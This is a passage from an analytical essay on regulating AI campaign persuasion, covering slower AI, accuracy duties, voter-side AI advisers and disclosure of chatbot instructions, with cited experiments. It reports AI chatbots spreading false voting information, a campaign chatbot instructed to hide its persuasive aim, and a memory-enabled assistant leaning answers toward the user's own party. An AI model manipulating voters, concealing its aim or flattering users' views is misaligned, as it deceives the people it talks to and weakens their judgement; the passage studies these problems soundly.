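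Debates would draw a smaller audience. If only about 1 text in 100 leads to a conversation now, fewer people might open a debate. Campaigns could also abuse the format by steering every exchange towards a topic that suits them, and the largest parties could use it to exclude everyone else. American courts might object to making one campaign carry its opponent's message, for the reasons in *Tornillo*. An election authority could avoid this objection by hosting debates itself and inviting campaigns, though the leading candidate would have little reason to accept.

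### Slower and more accurate AI

Strong persuaders make votes unstable, and limiting the speed and length of their messages addresses this. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was 4.2 points less persuasive when held to human speed and message length. If both systems moved Ruth by 13.9 points, one would have to be 72% more persuasive than the other to change her vote, compared with 103% if both moved her by 9.7 points. Officials could enforce the limits by checking times and word counts, so the rule gives a government little power to favour an opinion.

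Slowing the AI down wouldn't directly make its claims more accurate, because slower AI made fewer claims of every kind, and Ruth might not hear the one about her bus route. A campaign could make up for shorter messages by sending more of them, so a law would need to limit the whole conversation. It would also have to cover outside groups, which would otherwise have faster AI than the candidates. A delay would change little for some firms, such as Vector, which already has a second AI check each reply before sending it.

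That check is weaker than it sounds, because campaigns supply the material the AI relies on. An AI that sticks to Adler's speeches will repeat any mistake in them. A legal duty to be accurate would go further by penalizing false claims, which could restore the advantage truth has in the coin-flipping model of a trial. Hackenburg and colleagues think accuracy will have to come from the people who build and deploy the AI, since listeners can't detect errors well enough to enforce it.

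This is also the easiest rule for a government to abuse, for the reasons Mill gave. American law already restricts such a rule. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to punish speech. A narrower duty might cover only facts with an official answer, such as polling places and voting deadlines. Campaigns could also be required to publish the claims their AI makes, so that opponents and journalists can correct them. But they should publish only their own side of the conversation, because voters may tell the AI private things. One woman told Vector's AI about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone.

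### An AI adviser for the voter

A voter can't check a claim every 23 seconds, but an AI adviser working for her could. Ruth's adviser might look up the auditor's report while Adler's system was still talking, and tell her what both campaigns had left out. This would help with false claims, missing facts and one-sided conversations without restricting anyone's speech.

Today's assistants aren't reliable enough for the job. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that leading chatbots gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the day before the vote that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Some voters check one chatbot against another. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects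 people's experience of the world, told NPR this is better than asking the same model twice, but he has seen no evidence that it works.

He also worries that an adviser will tell people what they want to hear, leaving them more confident without teaching them much. The Princeton audit found a small effect of this kind. With ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on, its answers before the election leaned 0.10 standard deviations more towards the user's own party. The effect after the vote was smaller and could be due to chance. A shift that size would matter little in one conversation, but it pushes each voter away from the other side's arguments, which a good adviser should make sure she hears.

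Voters would also need equally good advisers, since Carro and colleagues found that a weak AI can judge worse after hearing both sides. If richer voters paid for the stronger adviser, that could worsen the inequality Thomas Christiano describes between well-informed and poorly informed citizens. Public money could pay for a good adviser for everyone, but whoever supplied it would have more influence than either campaign. An adviser that only quotes would reduce that risk. A volunteer in Pennsylvania used Claude to build a ballot guide and instructed it to take candidates' statements from their own speeches and official websites.

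### Telling voters what the AI is trying to do

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot from "a campaign promoting this policy" about one of 60 issues. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what participants saw before and during the conversation.

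| What participants saw | Average change in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Even among people who saw no label, 29.5% later remembered one. Also showing people the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced its persuasive effect by 6.83 points compared with the label alone, after statistical adjustment. The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 issues. People who saw this disclosure mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

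Showing people the chatbot's instructions addresses the objection that voters can't discount an influence they don't recognise. It reduced the chatbot's influence even though everyone had learned that a campaign was behind it, so knowing how a campaign plans to win your vote is apparently more useful than just knowing that it wants to. But one of the instructions told the chatbot to hide its persuasive aim. Some of the reduction may have come from people reading that instruction, and a campaign that removed it might lose less influence. The experiment also didn't test whether people discounted false claims more than true ones. If they discounted both equally, disclosure would make votes more independent and more stable without making them better informed.

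A campaign that voluntarily disclosed its aims would be at a serious disadvantage. If Brandt's campaign did so and Adler's showed only the label, Adler's AI would be about twice as persuasive as Brandt's. People who saw the full disclosure also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a campaign could misreport the instructions it gave its AI, and argue for binding disclosures that can be audited. An auditor would need access to the instructions on the supplier's computers, so the supplier's cooperation is essential here too.

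American courts may accept this rule more readily than spending limits, because the 2026 ruling treats disclosure as a less restrictive alternative. But the ruling discusses disclosure of donations and spending, and making a campaign show its script to every voter would demand much more.

A general warning about AI persuasion needs no cooperation from campaigns. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested one in two studies with 3,208 people, who were told that people can instruct AI to persuade and that it may then give biased or selective information. It found that the warning gave some protection. Schools or election officials could give the warning to everyone before a campaign began, including people whom only one side would later contact. But a voter who had been warned still wouldn't know which AI was trying to persuade her,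 so she might also distrust an AI adviser that was giving her accurate information.
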